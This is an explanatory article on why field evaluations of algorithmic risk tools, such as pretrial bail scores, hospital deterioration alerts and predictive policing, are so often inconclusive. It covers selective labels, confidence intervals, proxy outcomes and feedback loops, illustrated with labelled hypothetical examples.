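# Why field evaluations of deployed decision algorithms so often end inconclusive

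## What a field evaluation tries to find out and when its result is inconclusive

A risk tool is an algorithm that scores people, cases or places for the chance of a bad outcome, to help a person make a decision. Courts use such tools to estimate who will miss a hearing, hospitals to spot patients developing sepsis, and schools to find pupils likely to drop out. A field evaluation studies what a tool does in real use, rather than testing its scores on stored data. An agency that adopts a tool usually wants to know whether it has helped, but the evaluation is often inconclusive.

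American criminal courts have produced an unusually large body of evidence on this, much of it about pretrial release. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to come back, attach conditions such as supervision, demand cash bail (a sum the defendant must deposit to go free), or order jail. The defendant has not yet been convicted, so in principle jail is for people who would otherwise skip court or commit another crime, and the judge has to predict who they are. More than 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use a risk tool to help judges make this prediction, according to figures in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

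The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Triage Score*, which analyses their randomised trial in four Utah counties. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight inputs from their criminal history to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent activity. Each jurisdiction then converts the scores into a recommendation, using rules it sets to suit local circumstances and values. Utah judges made this first decision without a live hearing. They read a file with the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and the results of any criminal-history search they chose to run. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, they also had the PSA.

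### Three questions about one score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) distinguishes three questions that someone might mean by asking whether a tool like this "works". The first is whether the score predicts what it is supposed to predict, the second is whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and the third is whether decisions and outcomes improve once the judge can see the score.

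A tool's predictive validity is how well its scores match later outcomes. The share of predictions that turn out right is a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.70 means that a defendant who was later rearrested has a higher score than one who wasn't about seven times in ten, counting ties as half. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, so the scores rank defendants better than chance but still put many pairs in the wrong order. Because the AUC measures only ranking,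 a tool can have a high AUC and still overstate everyone's risk, and very few validation studies check for that.

The evidence on whether tools make better decisions than judges is mixed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated release decisions with a machine-learning model and estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' own decisions and found that the recommendations were wrong more often, mainly because they were needlessly harsh. A respectable AUC could not have settled the question in either case. Judges know things that are not among the tool's inputs (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and gang tattoos), but they also pay attention to things that do not matter.

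A tool that predicts better than the judge may still not change what happens in court. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, most jurisdictions treat the tool's recommendation as advice and judges frequently ignore it, so adopting these tools has done little to reduce cash bail and detention. People outside the courts ignore such tools too. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes, and the caseworkers largely disregarded it.

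Even if a judge follows every recommendation, defendants' behaviour may not change. A high score means that a defendant will probably reoffend if released without bail, but it doesn't show whether bail would prevent that. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types: those who will stay out of trouble whatever the judge decides, those who will reoffend whatever the judge decides, those who will reoffend only if released without bail, and those who will reoffend only if the judge imposes bail. A tool can reduce rearrests only by changing decisions about people whose behaviour depends on the decision, and two defendants with the same score may differ in whether theirs does.

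Scores sometimes help. Liu and colleagues mention a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They compare it with an observational study that suggested Wisconsin's dropout warning system had little or no effect.

### The outcome that never happens

Write Y for the outcome: 1 if police rearrest the defendant, 0 if they do not. Each defendant then has two possible values. Y(tool) is what happens if the judge sees the score, and Y(no tool) is what happens if the judge does not. The effect of the tool on that defendant is

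Y(tool) − Y(no tool),

which is −1 if the tool prevents a rearrest, +1 if it brings one about, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can calculate this for a single person. The judge either had the score or did not, so only one of the two values ever comes to exist. The other is the counterfactual.

Average effects are easier to estimate. An evaluator can observe the average of Y among people whose judges had the score, and can estimate what it would have been without the tool from a comparison group of people whose judges had no score. The less alike the two groups are, the less reliable the estimate. The tool is being compared with whatever the organisation would have done otherwise, for which Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual". In a bail court, that is the judge's own discretion, including its errors and biases. A tool's obvious faults or impressive features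 therefore don't settle whether it improves on existing practice.

Raw outcome rates are very weak evidence of what a decision caused. Among Utah defendants whose judges did not see the PSA, 9.8% were rearrested within two years when the judge released them without bail and the PSA recommended the same. The rate was 23.1% when the judge set bail and the PSA also recommended against simple release. Judges and the tool may both be able to recognise risk, or bail itself may make rearrest more likely. Imai and colleagues point out that these figures cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because nobody saw what the people given bail would have done without it. Everyone whose judge had the PSA can be compared with everyone whose judge did not, because defendants were assigned to those two groups at random.

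### Null, inconclusive, beneficial

Chance still leaves some error, because a different random split of the same defendants would have produced a slightly different estimate. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much the estimate could vary by chance. If the study were repeated many times and its assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. A wide interval means the data are compatible with many different effects.

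In a hypothetical county, police rearrest 20% of defendants before trial, and officials have decided in advance that a change of 2 percentage points in either direction would matter. Three invented studies estimate how a risk tool changes the rearrest rate.

| Invented study | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | −1 to +1 | Null result: the data exclude any effect large enough to matter |
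| B | 0 points | −6 to +6 | Inconclusive result: useful benefit and real harm both remain possible |
| C | −5 points | −7 to −3 | Benefit: even the weakest plausible effect is worth having |

Studies A and B have the same estimate, and "not statistically significant" accurately describes both. But in a county with 10,000 defendants a year, A limits the tool's effect to about 100 rearrests either way, while B leaves open anything from 600 fewer to 600 more. Professional evaluators can also confuse these two kinds of result. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) take a non-significant gap between 28% and 27% in Dane County, Wisconsin, to mean that the tool "simply had no effect". An interval such as −5 to +0.5 is also inconclusive, but it is more encouraging than B because it nearly rules out harm while leaving benefit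 and no effect possible.

Real results often fall between A and B. The percentages that Imai and colleagues publish for Utah imply a rearrest rate of about 16% in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it, a difference of about 0.8 points with an interval of roughly −0.6 to +2.3. A court that would worry only about a rise of 3 points can treat this as a null result, but with a margin of 2 points it is narrowly inconclusive. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without bail when they lacked the PSA and 23.6% when they had it. Whether that counts as an improvement depends partly on how bad one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues tried a range of values, and the more harm they attributed to bail, the wider the set of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA.

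A confidence interval accounts only for chance. Suppose study C had compared this year's defendants with last year's, and police had meanwhile cut back on arrests for reasons unrelated to the tool. The interval would still be −7 to −3, but the tool's true effect could be zero. A result can therefore be inconclusive because of the study's design even when its interval is narrow, and readers can't detect this from the interval alone.

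### How common the problem is

The best evidence on frequency comes from Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*. They searched 13 databases for studies that compared rates of detention, imprisonment or release between people assessed with a risk tool in real practice and people assessed without one. They found 22 studies, covering 1,444,499 people. Seventeen compared outcomes before and after a tool was introduced. One, a Philadelphia study published in 1985, used random assignment. The reviewers rated 13 of the 22 at serious risk of bias, most often because the study had not adjusted for differences between the groups or because other reforms were introduced alongside the tool.

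Viljoen and colleagues' pooled result changed from a benefit to inconclusive when they removed the studies at serious risk of bias. Across all the studies with usable numbers, the odds ratio for detention or another restrictive placement was 0.63, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.82. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If courts would lock up 40% of people without a tool, 0.63 corresponds to about 30% with one. After the removal, the ratio was 0.70, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.10, which corresponds to between about 23% and 42% of people locked up, given the same 40% without a tool.

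This does not show that tools leave detention unchanged, because the estimate moved only a little while the interval became much wider. Part of the weakening may also come from a change in the mix of decisions. All five discarded estimates concerned pretrial detention, where the apparent effect was largest (0.52). Of the 16 that remained, 12 concerned placements after conviction or its juvenile equivalent, where the pooled ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.26.

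The estimate for reoffending changed in the same way, from 0.85 (0.73 to 0.97) across all studies to 0.90 (0.79 to 1.02) without the most doubtful ones. Viljoen and colleagues graded the evidence as low for both placements and general reoffending, and as insufficient for violent reoffending. Only six of the 22 studies reported on racial disparities, and five of those six were at serious risk of bias. A brief from UMass Chan Medical School on a review of literature up to July 2023 is more reassuring about disparities, since more than a third of the articles found that tools reduced existing ones. But it also describes most of the studies as methodologically weak.

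Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, so their review was not systematic. Their evidence includes the review by Viljoen and colleagues, which means the two reviews are not independent. Their conclusion also describes average effects across a few tools in mostly American courts, and a tool could still do well in one place and badly in another.

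Several different obstacles produce results like these, and a single study can run into more than one:

- Courts find out whether a defendant would have reoffended on release only if they release that defendant.
- A warning that leads someone to prevent the predicted harm looks, in the later records, like a false alarm.
- Rates of crime, detention and illness rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the tool, and a before-and-after comparison mixes those changes with the tool's effect.
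- Comparisons at a cut-off score or between randomised groups are stronger, but they may cover only some of the people affected, and the groups can influence each other.
- Judges, doctors and caseworkers override scores, which leaves the tool fewer decisions to change.
- The most serious harms are rare, so a study may record too few of them to separate a useful reduction from luck.
- Vendors and agencies withhold data that an outside evaluator would need.
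- General-purpose AI models have spread so widely that few people remain unexposed and available as a comparison group.

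## Outcomes observed for only some of the people scored

A pretrial risk tool predicts whether a defendant will return to court if released. When a judge jails the defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and these labels are selective because earlier human decisions determine which cases have one.

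The cases without labels also differ from the rest. A judge forms a view of each defendant, partly from things nobody writes down, then releases those who look safe and jails those who look dangerous. The court therefore sees outcomes only for people a judge thought safe enough to release. If judges have any skill, the jailed defendants would have done worse on release than freed defendants with the same paperwork, but nobody knows how much worse.

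This problem also arises outside the courts. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it offers a loan and the applicant accepts the terms. A hospital may learn whether a patient has had a heart attack only if a doctor orders the test. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lists the same problem in child protection, hiring, education and tax audits. Similarly, a company that blocks a request to an AI model never learns what the user would have done with the answer.

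Outcomes are missing where a tool is more lenient than the human decision-maker. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a student for a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve very small loans. Where the model was stricter than the human loan officers, the company could check the model's predictions, because the officers had made the loan and the borrower had repaid or defaulted. Where the model would have approved someone the officers refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Similarly, an evaluator of a bail tool can check its recommendations to detain people whom judges released, but not its recommendations to release people whom judges detained, which is a problem when the tool is meant to increase releases.

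### One thousand defendants

In a hypothetical court, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 miss their court dates, a failure rate of 20%. Officials want to know whether a risk tool would have chosen better, so they run it on the same 1,000 files. It also recommends releasing 700 people.

| | Tool recommends release | Tool recommends jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 600 people, 96 missed court | 100 people, 44 missed court |
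| Judges jailed | 100 people, outcome unknown | 200 people, outcome unknown |

The judges released 600 of the 700 people on the tool's list and jailed the other 100. Of those released, 96 missed court. If all 100 people in jail would have appeared in court, the tool's failure rate would be 96 out of 700, or 13.7%. If all 100 would have missed court, it would be 196 out of 700, or 28%. The judges' failure rate of 20% lies within that range, so we can't tell from the data whether the tool or the judges did better.

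The 600 people on both lists affect the tool's and the judges' results equally, so the comparison depends on the people on only one list. Following the tool would mean jailing 100 people whom the judges released, 44 of whom missed court, and releasing 100 people whom the judges jailed. The tool does better if fewer than 44 of the second 100 would have missed court.

Collecting more cases does not narrow this range as it would a confidence interval. With 100,000 defendants in the same proportions, the range would still run from 13.7% to 28%, because it comes from outcomes that never happened.

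An evaluator can easily hide the problem by accident. If they test the tool only on released defendants, they will find that 96 of the 600 it would also have released, or 16%, missed court, and they may report that the tool beats the judges by 4 percentage points. That calculation assumes that the 100 jailed people would have missed court at the same rate as the 600.

Bail decisions involve more than a choice between release and jail. Liu and colleagues note that a person who pays bail goes free with a financial incentive to return to court. Even that person's recorded outcome is therefore a little different from what it would have been after release without bail.

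### Borrowing outcomes from similar defendants

An evaluator can impute the missing outcomes, which means estimating them from released people with the same recorded traits, such as age, charge and criminal history. Suppose that released defendants who resemble the 100 missed court 16% of the time. The evaluator then counts 16 failures among the 100, and the tool's failure rate becomes 112 out of 700. This is again 16%, but the estimate for the 100 now comes from people who match them, if only on recorded traits.

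The method assumes that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, the judge's decision is unrelated to risk. The assumption fails when judges act on unrecorded traits that predict risk. If a defendant told the judge that he planned to leave the state, the judge had a good reason to jail him that isn't in the data, and released defendants with the same recorded traits are a poor guide to what he would have done.

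The plausibility of the assumption depends on what the researchers can see. Imai and colleagues defend it for their Utah study on the grounds that they had everything in the files the judges used. If two judges with the same file reach different decisions, the difference then comes from the judges and is not evidence about the defendant. The researchers must still capture in a statistical model whatever in the arresting officer's written account influenced the judge, and few evaluators of other courts will have that account at all.

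Imputation also requires that some similar people were released, a condition known as overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where an arrest for murder or for an alleged breach of a domestic violence protective order can make a defendant ineligible for release. If courts always jail a group, a model can only estimate that group's outcomes by extrapolating from people charged with other things. The same paper argues that this is to be expected wherever experts decide which outcomes get recorded, because they decide by predicting the outcome, and there will be some people whom hardly any expert would release.

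More recent statistical work has not removed these conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact values for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness only under missing-at-random and overlap assumptions. When the judge may have seen information that isn't in the records, the paper derives only ranges, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

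### Using judges who release more

Judges differ in how many people they release, and many courts assign cases to them more or less at random. A lenient judge's caseload therefore includes outcomes for the kind of people stricter judges jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to build a method called contraction.

Suppose one judge in the invented court releases 900 of 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, and 200 of the 900 miss court. The evaluator ranks the 900 by the tool's score and removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the court had jailed them too. That leaves 700 people, the same number that the other judges release, and the court knows whether each of them appeared. If 110 of the 700 missed court, the failure rate is 15.7%, compared with 20% for the stricter judges. Random assignment makes the two caseloads comparable, including on traits that nobody recorded.

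However, the 15.7% measures the lenient judge and the tool combined, because the judge had already jailed 100 people before the tool's scores were used. Suppose that the tool's own list of 700 from this caseload includes 670 people whom the judge released, 104 of whom missed court, and 30 whom the judge jailed. The tool's failure rate then lies between 14.9% (104 of 700) and 19.1% (134 of 700). Even the higher rate beats the stricter judges in this example, because outcomes are missing for only 30 people rather than 100. Rambachan and colleagues point out more generally that contraction picks a single value from the range that the data allow.

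The approach also cannot assess a policy of releasing 95% of defendants if no judge releases more than 90%. It depends heavily on the most lenient judge's cases, which may be few. And it fails if cases are not actually assigned at random, for example because the lenient judge sits on the days when police bring in minor cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known application. Using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other strategies, it simulates cuts of up to 24.7% in crime with no change in the jailing rate, or up to 41.9% in jailing with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the simulated policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The paper also tests different assumptions about how often jailed defendants would have missed court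 compared with released ones, which is the right concern.

These large numbers come from a simulation in which the court follows the algorithm's choices. No court did so, though some gain of this kind may well be possible. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who worries most about violence will sometimes jail someone who is very likely to turn up for trial, and that decision would count as a mistake in a comparison of missed court dates.

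Other researchers extrapolate from differences between judges. In the invented court, 20% of released defendants miss court when judges release 70% of people, and 22.2% do when a judge releases 90%. A straight line through those two points predicts 23.3% if the court released everyone. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately and removed the discrimination the researchers had measured. Any such extrapolation is least reliable beyond the most lenient judge's release rate, because the people whom even that judge jails may be far riskier than the line predicts.

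Some studies also use judges' leniency to estimate how a decision affects people afterwards, for example whether jail makes them more likely to reoffend. These studies assume that judges who are stricter overall are stricter with every kind of person, at least on average. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a hypothetical example in which judges decide negligence cases, each involving 600 careless people and 400 careful ones. The first judge finds 59% of people liable and another finds 51%, but the first wrongly blames only 20 of the careful people, while the other wrongly blames 180.

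In the example, wrongful blame raises a careful person's chance of future negligence from 10% to 20%. As a result, 42 people in the careful group are later negligent after the first judge's verdicts, and 58 after the other's. If verdicts made no difference to the careless group, a researcher comparing the two judges would conclude that finding more people liable improves behaviour, even though the only effect of a liability finding in the example is to make careful people more negligent. A comparison of bail judges could mislead a researcher in the same way if the judges who jail more people are also better at recognising who will flee.

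### Limiting how different the jailed could be

Instead of assuming that jailed and released people are alike, an evaluator can set a limit on how different they are and report the range that follows. Rambachan and colleagues give a general version of this. For people with the same recorded traits,

overall risk = risk among the released + (share jailed × gap),

where the gap is the difference between the risk of the jailed and the risk of the released. A gap of zero brings back simple imputation. Allowing every gap that is logically possible brings back the widest range. Anything in between is a judgement about how much judges know that the records don't show.

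In the invented court, released people who were similar to the 100 jailed people missed court 16% of the time. An evaluator could assume that the jailed people, if released, would have missed court at least that often, but no more than some multiple of that rate.

| Most that the 100 could fail | Tool's failure rate | Compared with the judges' 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (same as lookalikes) | 16.0% | Better |
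| 32% (twice) | 16.0% to 18.3% | Better |
| 64% (four times) | 16.0% to 22.9% | Unclear |
| No assumption in either direction | 13.7% to 28.0% | Unclear |

The conclusion changes at 44%, or 2.75 times the lookalikes' rate. Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of tipping point a "breakdown" level. It gives people who disagree about the tool a specific question to debate. A former bail judge with no opinion on missing-data models may still have a view on whether the people she jailed were nearly three times as likely to abscond as similar people she released.

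The researchers applied their framework to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes than for those with lower ones. The researchers calculated how large the unrecorded differences would have to be for that disparity to disappear. Changing the assumption about these differences also substantially changed which applicants the model placed at low or high risk of default.

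The obvious weakness is that an evaluator cannot learn the right limit from the data. A tight limit produces a narrow range and a firm conclusion, but both result from the choice of limit. Other information can sometimes constrain that choice. When a court assigns cases at random, each judge's record puts bounds on the risk of the whole population. The lenient judge who released 900 of 1,000 defendants and saw 200 miss court shows that between 20% and 30% of all defendants would miss court if released. A judge who released 700 of 1,000 and saw 140 miss court shows only that the figure is between 14% and 44%. These bounds hold even if stricter judges are not stricter with every defendant, so the negligence example does not undermine them.

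### What randomising the score repairs

So far the judges have all worked without the tool. If the court instead shows the score to judges in a randomly chosen half of cases, part of the problem goes away. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court or by jailing someone who would have turned up. Court records show only the first kind of mistake. But if cases are randomly assigned to judges with or without the score, the two groups of defendants are alike apart from chance, so the same share of each would turn up if released. The records show how many of these people were released, and the rest are in jail. If the groups are the same size and judges with the score release 30 more people who turn up, they must be jailing 30 fewer who would have.

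| Per 1,000 defendants | Judges without score | Judges with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Released and appeared | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Jailed needlessly, if 750 would appear | 190 | 160 | −30 |
| Jailed needlessly, if 800 would appear | 240 | 210 | −30 |

Nobody knows whether 750 or 800 of the defendants would have appeared, but this does not affect the comparison, because the unknown total is on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. In this invented trial, the score prevents 40 mistakes per 1,000 defendants, 10 of one kind and 30 of the other, although the court still cannot say how many mistakes its judges make in total.

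Whether the change is an improvement can depend on how bad each mistake is. Let c be the cost of a needless jailing relative to a missed court date. The change in total cost is then

(1 + c) × (change in released people who miss court) − c × (change in people released).

In the table, with c equal to 1, that is 2 × (−10) − 20, or −40. D'Amour points out that evaluators already tend to track these two quantities, so a court or lender running a randomised trial needs no new data to use the result. Suppose instead that the score leads judges to release 40 more people, of whom 15 miss court. Judges then release 15 more people who miss court and needlessly detain 25 fewer, so the score is worth using only if c is above 0.6. The two kinds of mistake often harm different people. In lending, D'Amour notes, a bad loan harms the lender and a needless refusal harms the applicant.

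The argument assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a defendant that an algorithm has rated him a flight risk, and this changes his behaviour, the two groups no longer have the same share of people who would appear in court. It also assumes that a judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether the judge saw scores in earlier cases. To make the second assumption more credible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests in their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They found that the judge's error rate was about the same with or without access to the PSA.

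Another limitation is that this method defines a mistake only by what a defendant would do if released without bail. It therefore counts setting bail as correct for people who would miss court whatever the judge decides, although bail achieves nothing in those cases. Accounting for what defendants would do under either decision requires stronger assumptions.

Randomising the score does not fix the comparison between judges and the algorithm acting alone, because the algorithm does not make the decision in either half of the trial. An evaluator can run it afterwards on every file and see whom it would have released. But in each half, judges jailed some of those people, so the court cannot observe whether they would have appeared. The cancellation works only when the court can count everyone who was released and appeared.

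In the table of 1,000 defendants, the outcomes are unknown for the 100 people whom the judges jailed and the tool would release. Each of these people is a mistake by either the tool or the judges, so each can change the difference in mistakes by two. The tool acting alone could make between 88 fewer mistakes than the judges and 112 more. In the half of the Dane County trial where the judge worked without the PSA, 9.4% of all cases combined cash bail set by the judge with a PSA recommendation of release on a promise to return. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the data from that half alone leave a range almost 19 percentage points wide for the difference in mistake rates.

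Combining the two halves of the trial narrows the range a little. Suppose that in the invented trial, judges without the score release 600 people from the tool's list, of whom 96 miss court and 504 appear. Judges with the score release 610, of whom 90 miss court and 520 appear. The two groups are alike, so on a typical list of 700, at least 96 people would miss court and at least 520 would appear. That leaves 84 people whose outcomes are unknown, compared with 100 using only the first half and 90 using only the second. The tool's failure rate is therefore between 13.7% and 25.7%, a range that still includes the judges' 20%.

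A range like this can still settle a question if the tool is bad enough. This is how Ben-Michael and colleagues found the PSA's recommendations needlessly harsh without knowing the missing outcomes. They could also apply the method to Llama 3, a language model that had no role in the trial, because they needed only its recommendation for each file.

### When the outcome is on file but wrong

Even a court that released everyone would have trouble measuring outcomes. Its records of missed hearings would be fairly good because it sees who turns up, although they may not distinguish a person who fled from one who missed the bus. It would have no comparable record of crime. Rearrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the one of interest. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

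Suppose that 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a quarter of those in the second. The rearrest rates are therefore 10% and 5%. A tool built on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a validation study that uses the same records will appear to confirm this. Every released defendant has a recorded outcome, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

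This undermines the common advice to give a risk tool's algorithm all the data available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the reasoning behind this advice, which is that useful information will improve the predictions and the algorithm will discard the rest. With a faulty proxy, however, the algorithm may keep information because it predicts the proxy's errors. Adding neighbourhood to the tool would raise its AUC for rearrest, but it would also place some harmless people from the first neighbourhood above more dangerous people from the second, making the tool worse at ranking people by the crimes they commit.

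Evaluators sometimes choose a proxy because it is available for people whose true outcome is missing. Rambachan and colleagues mention a loan applicant's defaults on other credit, and the later health of patients whom doctors never tested for a heart attack. To use these proxies, an evaluator can assume that they match the true outcome as often for people who were refused a loan or a test as for people who got one. This assumption can fail. For example, a person with no other credit cannot default on it, and people refused a mortgage may be more likely to have no other credit.

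A proxy can also distort the result of a well-run randomised trial. Suppose a tool cuts the share of people who reoffend from 20% to 16%, and police arrest half of all offenders. The rearrest rate falls from 10% to 8%, so the benefit looks half its real size and is harder to tell from chance. Now suppose that judges with the tool also order closer supervision, so police catch 70% of offenders in that group. The group's rearrest rate is then 11.2%, compared with 10% without the tool, so the tool appears to increase reoffending even though it reduced it by a fifth.

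## Outcomes changed by the prediction itself

When people act on a tool's scores, their actions can change whether the predictions come true or whether anyone records the outcome. Through this feedback, the tool influences the outcomes later used to evaluate or retrain it. A harmful tool can look accurate as a result, and feedback can also make a tool look inaccurate when it is useful.

### When a warning works

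In a hypothetical hospital, a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. With ordinary care, 40% of those 100 would deteriorate, compared with 5% of the other 900. The hospital then starts sending alerts, and doctors give the flagged patients a treatment that halves their risk.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
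| Other patients who deteriorate | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Share of flags proved right | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of all events flagged) | 47% | 31% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The tool flags the same patients in both columns. In the second, treating those patients prevents 20 events, yet every measure of the tool's accuracy is worse. If the treatment had worked perfectly, no flagged patient would have deteriorated, and the AUC would have been 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

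A second tool might flag patients whose risk is only 20% and lead doctors to give them a useless treatment. The hospital would again see 20 events among the flagged patients and 45 among the rest. The first tool prevents 20 events and the second prevents none, but an evaluator with records only from after the launch cannot tell them apart, however many patients the hospital adds. Records from before the launch would show that accuracy fell, but a change in the hospital's patients could also explain the fall.

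Leaving treated patients out of the evaluation doesn't solve this problem. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed score, which leaves no untreated high-risk patients to study. If doctors leave some flagged patients untreated, those are probably the ones who look well. Evaluations of court algorithms have the same problem if they leave out jailed defendants.

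### When a prediction brings about the outcome

Doctors sometimes give patients less treatment because their prognosis is poor. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use prognostic scores to spare patients a harsh treatment that is unlikely to help. If the treatment would have helped, withholding it makes the predicted poor outcome more likely.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it keeps radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn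 the treatment from the people it was helping.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours, 70 of whom survive six months with or without radiotherapy. It also has 100 patients with fast tumours, of whom 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. If everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's accuracy, measured by AUC, is 0.60. If only the patients with slow tumours get it, 20 more people die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.70.

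An evaluator therefore needs to know what doctors did before the tool arrived. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, a helpful treatment should make the AUC fall. If it used to treat everybody and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, a rising AUC suggests harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved rules of this kind for a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They also found the harmful pattern in simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects. These results show that accurate models can do harm in this way, but not how often hospitals have deployed one that did.

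A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it scores at 30% go on to have the outcome. In the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after launch has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for people for whom treatment makes no difference. In the invented hospital, the tool predicts 40% and the records show 20%, and the difference is the tool's benefit. American and European medical regulators nevertheless recommend monitoring that concentrates on predictive performance, so a hospital that follows their guidance could withdraw a tool because its benefit made its predictions look inaccurate.

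### Patrols that follow the records

Police departments use some risk tools to decide where to send patrols. Extra patrols can raise an area's recorded crime, as they raised rearrests in the example of the two neighbourhoods. The department then feeds the new records into the tool, which predicts more crime there, so the department sends more patrols.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this using drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, but estimates based on a national health survey showed drug use fairly evenly distributed across the city. They ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive-policing software. The algorithm would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the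 rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. They then simulated feedback by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent officers. Over the simulated year, the gap between the algorithm's predictions for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city grew.

The 20% was an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) notes, the study did not use predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force. PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but PredPol also concedes by it that the mechanism is real for crimes that police find by looking for them.

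Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how extreme the feedback loop can become. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day the department draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The urn crudely represents a prediction based on past records.

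If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, and the result depends on chance in the early draws. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although its proportionate share would be 52%. The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100%.

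These extreme results depend on the department learning about crime only from its own patrols. Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the 11% area about 54% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's algorithm, which is more complicated than an urn, and found that it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

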